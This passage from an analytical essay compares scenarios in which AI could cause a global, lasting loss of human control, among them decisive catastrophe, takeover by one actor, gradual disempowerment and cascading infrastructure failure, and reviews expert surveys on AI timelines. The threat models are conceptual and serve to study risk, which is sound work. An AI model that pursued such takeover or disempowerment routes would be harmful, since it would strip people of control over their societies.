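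The argument that the change would be permanent is stronger than the argument that it would be global. People who no longer had money, skills or the power to strike would find it hard to regain them, which would be a clear case of hysteresis. Competition explains why countries would move in the same direction, but it doesn't show that they would all complete the transition. Many countries have stayed much poorer than their rivals for generations without disappearing. To force them to change, the leading countries would have to invade them, buy them up or cut them off from something they needed.

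The comparison with oil also suggests that outcomes would vary by country. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were well established before it found any. People in countries with strong institutions might keep control after people elsewhere had lost it, which would be partial tipping. Even if people in every country eventually lost control, the change would be gradual. It might seem abrupt only to those who tried to regain control and found they could not.

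### Resistance and expectation

Jedlička thinks this account portrays people as too passive. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811–12, and to the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers attacked threshing machines. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect AI to help governments predict and prevent unrest.

The history supports the prediction of conflict better than the hope that conflict will change the outcome. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived. He also suggests that today's threatened workers may organise better because many are highly skilled. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI.

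He also expects AI to affect countries differently because their institutions differ. The European Union's tradition of protecting workers may help it cope with job losses, while the Chinese government can control both how companies use AI and what people say about it.

Jedlička adds his own scenario, a "social singularity", in which the expectation of extremely powerful AI causes a sudden break in society, whether or not that AI ever arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe their bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. A widespread belief that superintelligence was a year away could similarly lead to emergency laws, attacks on data centres or a military confrontation.

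As with rival blocs, fear could link countries that share no suppliers, because news reaches all of them on the same day. But a simultaneous scare need not lead to a single outcome. One government might ban advanced AI while another took over its leading company and sped up development. Jedlička admits that the timing and results of such upheavals are very hard to predict, so his scenario adds to the range of possible futures without showing which are likely.

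### How a local failure would become global

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe what would have to go wrong at each step of one route to catastrophe. A failure in one local system has to spread through the systems that depend on it. Its effects then have to hinder the response, for example by cutting the phone lines that repair crews use. Governments, companies and emergency services have to lose the ability to work together, even if they still have the equipment and the knowledge. For the damage to become permanent, every realistic means of recovery also has to fail.

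The CrowdStrike outage followed only part of this sequence. The faulty update reached many countries before CrowdStrike withdrew it, but technicians could still communicate, knew what to repair and had working copies of the software. The fact that a failure can spread quickly therefore doesn't show that people would be unable to contain it.

Sienicki and Sienicki stress that safeguards can also share dependencies. If four safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all four would fail together one time in 10,000. If they instead fail exactly when a shared communications network does, all four would fail together one time in ten.

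They also separate catastrophes that lead to permanent loss from permanent losses that need no catastrophe:

total risk = (chance of a catastrophe) × (chance that it leads to permanent loss) + (chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a 5% chance of leading to permanent loss if it does, that route contributes 0.5% to the total risk of permanent loss. If gradual disempowerment contributes another 2%, the total is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it involves no sudden event. Their analysis is useful as a list of what anyone telling a frightening story must explain, but it can't show how likely any of the steps are.

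### How the scenarios compare

| Scenario | Single? | Abrupt? | Global? | Lasting? | What links the regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive catastrophe | Yes, one system causes it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Force and common technology |
| Accumulated harms | Many causes, one collapse | Only at the end | Only if most societies are fragile together | Assumed more than shown | Common technology, power and markets |
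| One actor in control | Yes | If its lead grows quickly | Yes, by definition | Probably | Force, or the threat of it |
| Gradual disempowerment | No, many parallel changes | No | Uncertain | Probably | Competition and imitation |
| Social singularity | Perhaps one scare, but many responses | Yes | Perhaps, with different outcomes | Uncertain | Shared expectations and imitation |
| Escaped local failure | Yes, one connected chain | It can be | Only if containment fails | Only if recovery fails | Shared infrastructure |

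The scenarios of a decisive catastrophe and a takeover by one actor best fit an abrupt global transition, but they also require the most capable AI. Gradual disempowerment requires less capable AI, but it is slow. Escaped failures and accumulated harms could be abrupt with weaker AI, but it is harder to explain why the world would not recover from them.

### When experts expect very capable AI

AI Impacts, a research group, runs the best-known survey of AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a round of this survey answered by 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The round a year earlier had put that date at 2060.

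Small differences in wording changed the forecasts substantially. Respondents' forecast for when machines would be able to do every occupation was 2116, 69 years later than their forecast for every task. That gap is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks. Respondents were also told to consider whether the technology was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, so the forecasts leave out one of the main factors that determine whether countries change together.

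The survey also asked about an argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. A small majority of respondents thought the argument had at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. In the 2022 survey, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that the world's technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines matching people at every task, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years. That question concerned the world's total progress, which laboratories in one or two countries could raise by themselves.

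*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports an expert panel's forecasts for AGI. Its demanding standard requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it by 2050, and superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions, expected it by 2047. Because the 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century, the experts' answers imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rather than 50%.

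In 2025 the median expert on the institute's panel expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of American work hours by 2030. That would be a large change in how Americans work, but the forecast covers only one country, and AI can assist with a job without changing it much.

Some researchers expect faster progress. In September 2026 more than 20 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study* (2026), the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark can see unreleased systems, but their companies benefit if people believe AI is about to become very powerful. Even if AI does automate such projects,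 several more steps would have to follow before most people's lives changed.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Expert panels have tended to underestimate AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also gave low probabilities to the results that AI achieved on several other tests.

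The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, has made the opposite mistake. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027 while the US and China race each other. When the project graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, although most of its other predictions were on track. At that pace, a development predicted to take two years would take about three.

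The project graded its own work, and the grades cover only the early part of the scenario, before AI takes over research. They are fair evidence that its forecasters understand near-term AI progress, but they don't test the claim that progress will accelerate once AI takes over research, or the scenario's assumptions about the rest of the world.

### Forecasting a simultaneous change

None of these survey questions is about whether most countries would change within the same few years. To estimate that from an AGI forecast, a forecaster must also judge how likely such a change would be once AGI arrived. Suppose two forecasters both give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. If it does, one sees a 10% chance that most countries will change within the following five years, and the other sees a 60% chance. Despite sharing an AGI forecast, they would put the chance of AGI followed by such a change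 at 4% and 24%.

A survey could, for example, ask forecasters how likely it is that, within some five-year period before 2050, the share of adults in paid work will fall by at least a quarter in countries that hold most of the world's people, and still be that low ten years later. This question would cover size, speed, reach and persistence together, at least for one kind of economic change. The survey could then ask how their answer would change if the leading country stopped using AI, to learn whether they expected a cascade or a common driver.

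Scoring such a forecast would take decades. A survey could provide earlier feedback by asking how many months a given change in American call centres would take to reach those in India and the Philippines.
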